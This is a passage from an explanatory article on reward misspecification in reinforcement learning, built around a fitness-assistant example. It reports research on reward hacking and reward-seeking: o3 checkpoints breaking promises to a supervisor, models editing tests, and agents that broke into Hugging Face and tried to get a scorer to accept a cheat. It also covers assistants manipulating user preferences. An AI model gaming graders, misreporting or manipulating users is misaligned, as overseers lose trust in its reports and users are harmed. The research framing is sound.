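Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$. In the example, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to about 10.3 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1, so a modest improvement in the proxy allows much more training. A larger policy did not noticeably move the peak.

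*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human comparisons without training a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Long answers are a common exploit, but penalising them didn't remove the problem either and may have made it worse.

The other extension concerns data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the designer allows, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

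$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. In their model, the policy has no information about any other answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of those covered. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9, so a hundred times as much data adds little more than one standard deviation.

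The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, a thousand comparisons from fitness coaches would justify a divergence of about 7, and a million would justify about 14. The designer has to square the number of comparisons to double the allowed divergence. The proof assumes that the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another, which isn't true of real training plans. Even so, the predicted relationship explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

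Gao's and Aouad's experiments both treat a model's scores as the goal. They leave out the gap between what people choose and what they want, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is another source of over-optimisation.

### Keeping a separate measure of the goal

The proxy's score usually rises throughout training, so the designer can't use it to tell when performance on the actual goal peaks. They need a measure of the goal that the reward does not use. For the fitness assistant, this could be a treadmill test every three months. For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges and found that factual correctness fell while the rubric score rose.

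A separate measure helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the reward. A second step count from the same wristband would also rise on the bus. The designer also has to keep the measure out of the optimisation. If the designer trains fifty assistants and keeps the one whose users do best on the treadmill, the treadmill test has become a proxy too, and some of that assistant's lead will be luck. A language model may also detect that it is being tested, which OpenAI says has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

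### Stopping early

A designer who cannot measure the goal during training can still stop early if they know roughly how wrong the reward could be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why performance on the goal often rises before it falls, and derives a stopping rule from that explanation.

Suppose the user has three free hours a day, and the assistant can fill them with exercise or extra sleep. An hour of exercise adds 1 point to the user's health and an hour of sleep adds 1.5, but the reward is 2 for exercise and 1 for sleep. Training starts with neither and moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest, adding two hours of exercise for each hour of sleep. Health improves too. At two hours of exercise and one of sleep, the reward is 5, health is 3.5 and the free hours are full. The assistant can then raise the reward only by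 replacing sleep with exercise. At three hours of exercise and no extra sleep, the reward is 6 and health has fallen to 3.

The same thing happens in larger problems. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies form a many-sided solid, and the reward and the goal are each a direction in that space. While training moves through the interior, performance on the goal rises as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may reduce performance on the goal.

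The rule is to stop training when the reward gained per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the reward vector, where $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer believes there could be between the reward and the goal. In the example, the angle is about 30 degrees and the threshold is 1.11. The reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance at first, but by only 0.71 once the day is full, so the rule stops training at the right moment. A designer who believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would calculate a threshold of 0.58 and continue training, and the user would lose sleep.

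In simulations on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a decline in any goal within the angle. If exercise had been worth even more to the user than it counted for in the reward, they would have missed some benefit by stopping at two hours. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential, and suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expert judgements.

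### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of stopping training, the designer can penalise the agent for moving away from a policy that already behaves acceptably. RLHF usually does this by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

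Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong distance. They start from the premise that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers stuck on the ramps.

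In their definition, a proxy has a correlation $r > 0$ with the goal across the situations and actions that a trusted *base policy* produces. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the agent worse than the base policy by the true goal. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{goal}}$ be the trained policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

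$$\Delta_{\text{goal}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. If the proxy gain is 0.9 and $\chi^2$ is 1, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees that the goal improves by at least 0.38 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.4, the bound falls slightly below zero, so improvement is not guaranteed.

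The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to how much more common a situation has become, while the KL divergence in the usual penalty grows only with the logarithm. It also measures changes in the situations the agent reaches, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choices it makes in each one. The second difference matters for health, where small changes in daily choices add up. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy that overemphasized the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices similar to the base policy's, but it drove the patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

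The table gives the true reward in that test and in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. Higher is better, and the glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | −11.17 |
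| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The chi-squared penalty achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement for glucose but only 11 percent for the pandemic. Staying close to the base policy can prevent harm, but it can't restore a consideration that the proxy leaves out. These results are also somewhat optimistic because, for each method, they use the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a real designer could not observe.

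The method also needs a good base policy, because the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. If the fitness assistant starts from the habits of coaches who never recommend swimming, the penalty will discourage it from discovering that swimming suits a user with a bad knee. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement because it limits discovery in this way, although here the designer can relax the limit by reducing the penalty.

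### Changing the reward and training again

A designer who catches an exploit can correct the reward. Rosu and Wang (2026) needed three attempts to design the reward in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to train a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted in them.

The first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. The second gave credit for identifying the planted behaviour, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established. For the third, a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the better one. Half of the training cases now used models with nothing to find, so raising false alarms no longer increased the reward. After three passes through the training data, the auditor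 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never accused a harmless model.

This worked partly because Rosu and Wang had planted the behaviours themselves, so they could recognise a false finding. The designer of the fitness assistant has no list of correct answers and would have to notice the bus rides first, perhaps because a user complained.

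When people's judgements provide the reward, the designer can correct it by collecting new judgements on the agent's current behaviour and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if $k$ rounds of retraining divide the distance equally, the gain becomes $d(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$. In the earlier example, dividing the distance of 4.5 into four equal rounds raises the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as accurate as the first and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. New judgements don't help with an exploit that the judges can't see.

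### Models that pursue the grader's approval

Correcting a reward stops an exploit from being rewarded, but whether it also removes what the agent learned from the exploit depends on what that was. The agent might have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult software tests. Or it might have learned to work out what its *grader*, the process that scores it, will reward and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*.

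Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants the grader's approval and one that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite style.
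2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If each copy adopts the style that it believes the grader prefers, the model favours the grader over the users. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

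They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The clearest results come from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A designer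 who tested both checkpoints only with the second set of documents would therefore have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

Training on an exploitable reward strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned more than a narrow habit. The result also fits *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, which Højmark and colleagues cite as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

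Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some reward-seeking. In tests designed to elicit it, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by comparing versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too limited or too different to produce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

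Theoretical work is starting to address when reward-seeking should appear. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes it more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, whereas a trick for editing tests helps only on tasks that have tests to edit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Designers could eventually use such measurements to identify which part of a reward to change.

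Agents have also shown an interest in their scoring outside experiments designed to reveal it. In a June report, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. In August, METR and Redwood published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked. Because this was an evaluation, the scores presumably did not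 affect the agents' training. We would expect this behaviour from agents that had learned to care about scores, but it does not prove that training on flawed rewards caused it.

### What a patch leaves behind

Suppose one in ten of the fitness assistant's users has a wristband that counts bus rides as steps. One version of the assistant tries to get people walking, and another tries to raise the recorded step count. The two versions give the same advice and earn the same reward with most users, but the second earns more with users whose wristbands miscount, so training favours it.

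The designer then discovers the bus rides and fixes the step counter. Recommending them no longer earns reward, and the assistant soon stops. But the two versions now earn the same reward with every user, so training no longer favours either, and an assistant that had learned to raise the count may go on doing so. The difference will show only when another flaw appears, such as a new wristband that counts hand movements. Until then, the repair will appear to have worked by every measurement the designer has.

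Højmark and colleagues make the same argument about language models. A model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards, and does it, gets at least as much reward as one that shares the developer's aims, so more training examples may not remove this tendency. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader checks in that setting. They cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

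Developers can change the instructions as well as the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it does not teach the model to act against their wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy, since the model can still generalise badly.

A designer can also return to a checkpoint from before the exploit began and retrain with the corrected reward. This discards what the agent learned from the exploit, along with everything useful it learned after the checkpoint. It may not remove reward-seeking entirely, since even the early o3 checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. The designer also has to know when the exploit began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that repeating their test during training could help, because a sudden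 increase in this sensitivity might reveal a flawed reward early, but they have not yet tried this.

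## Goals that change, and agents that can change them

A reward that suited the fitness assistant's user in March can be wrong by June. The user may have hurt a knee, or tried swimming and liked it more than running, or the assistant may have persuaded them to settle for less exercise. In all three cases the log shows that the user stopped accepting runs, but the designer should respond differently to each.

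### Three kinds of change

An injured knee changes the user's circumstances but not what they care about. One reward function can cover both situations if the state includes the knee's condition, for example by giving a run 3 points when the knee is healthy and −5 when it is sore. The designer mainly has to make sure the assistant finds out about the injury.

A user's earlier choices can be poor evidence of what they want if they later discover an option they like more. Suppose they run on 20 mornings, then try swimming and swim on the next 10. Fitting the noisy-rationality formula to all 30 mornings gives the result that they prefer running, although they have not chosen it since they tried swimming. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person already acts almost optimally. In its model, a learner gets better at pursuing a fixed reward,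 and an observer has to estimate that reward from the learner's states and actions alone. Because the reward stays the same as the behaviour changes, the observer's estimate can still be right or wrong.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a broader version of this idea, in which the assistant aims for what the user would want if better informed. They call it a partial solution because people's wants also drift, or adapt to whatever is available, without those people becoming better informed.

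The hardest case is when the assistant's own actions change what the user wants, and there is good evidence that conversation with an AI can do this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared people steered towards stricter moral judgements, people steered towards more lenient ones and a control group. The shifts lasted, and people may not have been aware of the influence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome that change, so a designer can't treat all influence as harmful.

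### A reward function that the agent can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable $\theta$ to the usual reinforcement learning problem. It stands for the user's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how they rate an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's action $a_t$ influences both the next state of the world and the next cognitive state:

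$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Simply adding $\theta$ to the state, as a designer might add the condition of a knee, doesn't tell the agent what to maximise. If the user would rate Tuesday's workout differently on Tuesday and in December, the designer still has to decide which rating counts. Three obvious answers are the preferences the user has at each moment, at the start and at the end:

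$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t} r(t \mid \theta_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} r(t \mid \theta_0), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t} r(t \mid \theta_H)$$

Here $r(t \mid \theta)$ is the reward that $R_\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta_H$ are the user's first and last cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the user's cognitive state develop differently than it would if the agent did nothing.

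### Ten days of recommendations

Suppose the assistant recommends one item a day for ten days, such as a workout video. The user's ratings depend on whether they have seen a persuasive item:

| | Item A | Persuasive item | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Preferences after persuasion | 2 | 0 | 9 |

One plan recommends A every day. The other shows the persuasive item on day one and B on the remaining nine days. The table shows how both plans score under the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare, assuming the user's preferences would stay the same without the assistant.

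| Whose ratings count | A every day | Persuade, then B | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | 50 | 81 | Persuasion |
| The user's at the end | 50 | 81 | Persuasion |
| The user's at the start | 50 | 9 | A |
| Those the user would have had without the assistant | 50 | 9 | A |
| The user's at each moment, with influence forbidden | 50 | Not allowed | A |
| The user's today, ignoring later days | 5 on day one | 0 on day one | A |
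| One set that the designer chooses | 50 or 20 | 9 or 81 | A or persuasion |
| Both sets, each compared with having no assistant | 50 and 20 | 9 and 81 | A allowed, persuasion not |

The last standard, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, has two parts. A plan must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences, and no other plan that passes this test may match or beat it by every set and beat it by at least one. If inaction is worth 0, both plans pass the first part. The persuasion plan fails the second because showing B on all ten days scores 10 by the original preferences and 90 by the others. Showing B every day is allowed, although the original user would rate each day at only 1. If the user would have watched A without any help, inaction is worth 50 by the original preferences, and any plan that includes B fails. The result depends on what the designer counts as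 inaction.

Over $n$ days, the persuasion plan earns $9(n-1)$ under real-time preferences and the other plan earns $5n$, so persuasion earns more in total from the third day onwards. Carroll and colleagues generalize this to problems with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. They prove that if the best long-run average reward is higher after influence than without it, real-time preferences create an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough.

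A short horizon is not a reliable remedy, though. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and damages trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Why none of the standards is safe everywhere

Some common training methods resemble these standards, under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time uses real-time preferences, because people click on what they want at that moment. Asking people to rate a finished conversation comes closer to using final preferences, which may help explain why models learn to flatter their raters. A designer who fits a reward model to the user in January and trains the assistant on it for the rest of the year uses initial preferences.

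Final preferences give the assistant even more freedom to influence the user than real-time ones. In the ten-day example, it could show B for nine days to a user who rates it at 1, then persuade them on the last day to rate it higher. Those ten days are worth 81 by the final preferences.

A reward fitted to a user's initial preferences can lock the user into them. If someone believes in conspiracy theories when the designer fits the reward, the best policy under that reward may be to keep them believing, and to persuade them again if they change their mind. Refitting the reward later may not help, because a user who still holds the belief would express the same preference. Such a reward can also encourage the system to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the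 life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates each day at −10.

The trap can also close gradually when the assistant keeps updating its picture of the user. Let $V$ be the user's values, $M$ the assistant's model of them, and $E$ the values that would suit current conditions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, Tomašev and colleagues assume that

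$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t).$$

The assistant learns at rate $\lambda$ and pulls the user towards its model with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the user towards $E$ with strength $w$. If conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, these equations imply that the user's values eventually trail behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

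Without the assistant's pull, the gap would be $v/w$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, it is six times as large, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is only 1.2 times as large. A fitness assistant that still models its user as a runner could slow the user's adjustment to a bad knee in this way. In the model, people also use the assistant more when $M$ is close to $V$, whether or not either is close to $E$. $M$ and $V$ can therefore match exactly while both are out of date. The pull $\alpha$ is an assumption, and the model does not show how strong it is in real life.

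The cautious standards have the opposite weakness, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. A tired user on the sofa rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge to exercise at −100. Once energised, they rate the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when they are tired. An assistant that follows ParetoUD, or maximises real-time reward with influence forbidden, leaves the user on the sofa. An assistant that maximises plain real-time reward nudges them if it plans at least three steps ahead.

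The paper uses exactly the same numbers for nudging a user to exercise, which may seem the better choice, and for a system that turns a user into a conspiracy theorist. A rule based only on the ratings and how they change therefore can't favor nudging in the first case and holding back in the second. Anyone who wants both results needs something outside the formula to distinguish exercise from conspiracy theories.

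Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and use numbers they chose, so the analysis proves that each standard can fail but doesn't show how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every possible set of preferences and how each action changes them. Real designers know much less, but because the standards fail even with full knowledge, better measurement alone would not remove the problem.

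Adding up ratings from different times to get 81 also assumes that a point from the persuaded user is worth as much as a point from the original one. If persuasion merely made the user more generous with high ratings, the extra points mean nothing. The original user could try to block the plan by rating the persuasive item at −32, which lowers its total to 49. But if the persuaded user then rated B at 10, the total would rise to 58, and neither version of the user would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

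*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and over a whole period. In the ten-day example, a limit of 1 point a day would prevent the sudden rise in B's rating from 1 to 9 but allow the same rise over eight days, so a limit on the total is needed too. Such limits are less restrictive than a ban on influence, but they would still slow an assistant helping someone come to enjoy exercise.

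### Can later approval justify the influence?

Laurie Paul, a philosopher, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argue that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. The persuasion plan in the example passes this test, since the persuaded user values it at 81 and the alternative at 20. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. He suggests requiring people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. The persuasion plan fails this test because the original user values it at 9 and the alternative at 50. Nudging the tired user also fails, which shows how much the stricter test can exclude. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's condition to long sequences of actions.

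In earlier work on how people should choose for their own changing selves, Pettigrew proposed a weighted average of past, present and future preferences. If the persuaded user's preferences have weight $q$ and the original ones $1-q$, the two plans score

$$50(1-q) + 20q = 50 - 30q \qquad\text{and}\qquad 9(1-q) + 81q = 9 + 72q.$$

Persuasion scores higher once $q$ exceeds about 0.40. The formula makes the disagreement precise but does not determine $q$. Paul did not find the approach convincing, and has argued that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and overlooks what unites those moments into one life.

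Another option is to judge a change by how it came about. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry. It argues that rhetoric tends to undermine people's ownership of their views, while inquiry preserves their autonomy. A fitness assistant could show users their sleep data and ask what they make of it, rather than frighten them into going to bed earlier. In some cases, this distinction could separate exercise from conspiracy theories when the ratings cannot. It is less clear how it applies when someone starts to enjoy running only because the assistant got them to run.

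### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training general-purpose assistants to meet the standards of their role rather than to satisfy preferences. They want the people affected by an assistant to negotiate those standards. In their view, a good assistant is uncertain about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and refuses to harm others. It lets the user's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. Preferences still matter as information about the person, and a reward function may be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries.

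When developers ask people to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, the raters usually apply standards for a good answer instead of reporting what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such training already aligns models with norms, although researchers describe it as learning human preferences.

In a case from Carroll and colleagues, a user with health problems asks an assistant to help them be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, the user tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant would refuse if it followed the user's initial preferences, but order the food if it followed their real-time preferences. A good human assistant might remind the user of the earlier request, ask whether something has changed, and respect the answer. People can often judge conduct like this without deciding how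 much weight to give each of the user's past and future selves.

The proposal still requires someone to decide which forms of influence are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to society. Training would also need a score for how well the assistant follows the norms, which an agent can exploit like any other rubric. Even so, the approach seems more promising for a fitness assistant than the eight formulas, because a norm can treat exercise and conspiracy theories differently.

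### Systems that learn from corrections

Two systems from 2026 update what an agent learns from during training or use. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to help simulated users over several turns. A coding agent reads the training logs at regular intervals and can revise the simulated users, the rewards and the learning algorithm's settings without stopping the run. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the overall score on two benchmarks was 0.627, compared with 0.545 for the best earlier reinforcement learning method. On one of the benchmarks, ColBench, the trained model has to write code for a simulated collaborator who can see a hidden solution. Its success rate was 60.0 percent, up from 43.9 percent.

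The logs also show why such revisions need checking. The coding agent made the simulated collaborator volunteer information more often, and success rose. But the rate at which the model asked questions fell from 40 to 26 percent, so the coding agent reversed the change.

EAU does not directly address changing preferences. Its simulated users know what they want from the start and reveal it when asked, so the model has to discover a fixed goal. No real user corrects the reward. One training task scores the model on persuading a simulated user, a skill worth monitoring when the concern is an assistant's influence on its users. The result on that task rose from 0.556 to 0.726.

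*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections from software developers at Tencent Cloud. When a model suggests code, Echo records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the developer has finished working there, and extracts the code that remains in between. Another language model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion. The researchers then train the suggesting model to imitate the trimmed code, without using a reward. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.01 to 37.55 percent.

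Echo can handle changed circumstances because new projects produce new corrections. It also helps when developers work out what they want while editing, because it learns from the final version rather than the first attempt. But Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a temporary workaround. Echo also follows each piece of work for only minutes or hours, while a fitness assistant would need to follow its user for months. The assistant would also have no equivalent of finished code that has to run without errors.

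Echo cannot distinguish a developer's own preferences from those the tool has encouraged. It learns from both the suggestions developers accept unchanged and those they edit. If developers gradually adopted the tool's patterns, their acceptances would feed those patterns back into training, and the acceptance rate would rise just as it would if the suggestions had improved.

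## A higher-level learner that sets the reward of a primary agent

In the EAU system, a coding agent revised a language model's rewards during training. A fitness assistant could work in a similar way. A *primary agent* would suggest walks and bedtimes and learn from a reward, while a *higher-level learner* monitored the results and adjusted that reward. The higher-level learner also needs an *outer objective* to maximise, which might be a score in a game or the user's satisfaction.

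Silver and Sutton propose using a higher-level learner to set a primary agent's reward when the goal is open-ended, such as better health. The research behind this idea began with the easier problem of helping agents learn faster when the goal was known.

### Why the best training reward can differ from the goal

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the *optimal reward problem* in 2009. They distinguished the score a designer uses to judge an agent from the reward the agent trains on, and asked which reward leads to the highest score. For an agent with unlimited time and computing power, no reward would work better than the score itself. Real agents have limited time to learn, limited memory and imperfect learning algorithms, so they may score higher when trained on a different reward.

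Evolution provides an analogy. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but an animal can't learn from a signal that arrives after its death. It learns instead from hunger, pain and taste, which arrive within minutes and usually steer it towards useful behaviour.

The Hungry Thirsty world has the same structure, since only time spent fed counts towards the score. A small penalty for thirst may teach the agent to drink long before it could discover from the score alone that drinking leads to eating.

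Researchers call the task's own score the *extrinsic* reward and the reward used for training the *intrinsic* reward. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that determine the primary agent's policy and $\eta$ the numbers that determine its intrinsic reward. The two levels are then

$$\max_\eta \; J_{\text{out}}(\theta_T), \qquad \text{where} \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \frac{\partial J_{\text{in}}(\theta_t, \eta)}{\partial \theta}.$$

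On the right, the primary agent repeatedly updates its policy in steps of size $\alpha$ to raise $J_{\text{in}}$, its expected return under the intrinsic reward. On the left, the higher-level learner looks for the $\eta$ that gives the best value of the outer objective after $T$ of these updates. In practice, it averages over many tasks and starting policies, because a useful reward should work for more than a single agent in a single run.

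Eureka's search for reward programs also has this form, with a fixed task score as the outer objective. Eureka trained a new agent on every candidate reward, and Singh, Lewis and Barto also had to search exhaustively. This kind of search is feasible with few candidates, but not when the reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters.

### The meta-gradient

A faster method is to calculate how a small change in the reward would alter the policy, and how that change in the policy would alter the outer objective. If $\theta'$ is the policy after one update, the chain rule of calculus gives

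$$\frac{dJ_{\text{out}}(\theta')}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial J_{\text{out}}}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta} = \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 J_{\text{in}}}{\partial \eta\, \partial \theta}.$$

This derivative is the *meta-gradient*. The higher-level learner adjusts $\eta$ slightly in the direction that raises the outer objective, and then the primary agent trains on the new reward.

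Suppose $\theta$ is the number of hours of exercise that the fitness assistant suggests each week. Its reward is highest at $\eta$ hours, and the user is most satisfied with 3 hours:

$$J_{\text{in}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \eta)^2, \qquad J_{\text{out}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$$

The assistant starts with $\theta = 0$, $\eta = 1$ and a step size of 0.5. One round of learning goes as follows:

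1. The slope of the inner objective is $\eta - \theta = 1$, so the assistant moves to $\theta' = 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ hours.
2. At 0.5 hours, the slope of the user's satisfaction is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$.
3. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount would have raised $\theta'$ by half as much, because the step size is 0.5.
4. The meta-gradient is therefore $2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$.
5. With a step size of 0.4, the higher-level learner moves $\eta$ to $1 + 0.4 \times 1.25 = 1.5$.

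In the next round, the assistant's suggestion moves to 1 hour and the peak of the reward moves to 1.9. After ten rounds, the assistant suggests about 2.86 hours a week. The higher-level learner used only the slope of the user's satisfaction, which is how steeply satisfaction would rise or fall with a little more exercise. It did not need the user's ideal of 3 hours as an input. In this example a formula provides the slope, but with a real user the assistant would have to estimate it from ratings.

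### From one setting to a whole reward

Early uses of meta-gradients in reinforcement learning adjusted only a few numbers. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) tuned the discount factor and a setting for how much the agent relies on its own forecasts, both while the agent was learning. Their method set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. For the fitness assistant, the method could start with a discount factor that emphasises the next few days and move to one that gives December more weight. But people still have to choose the discount factor for the outer objective.

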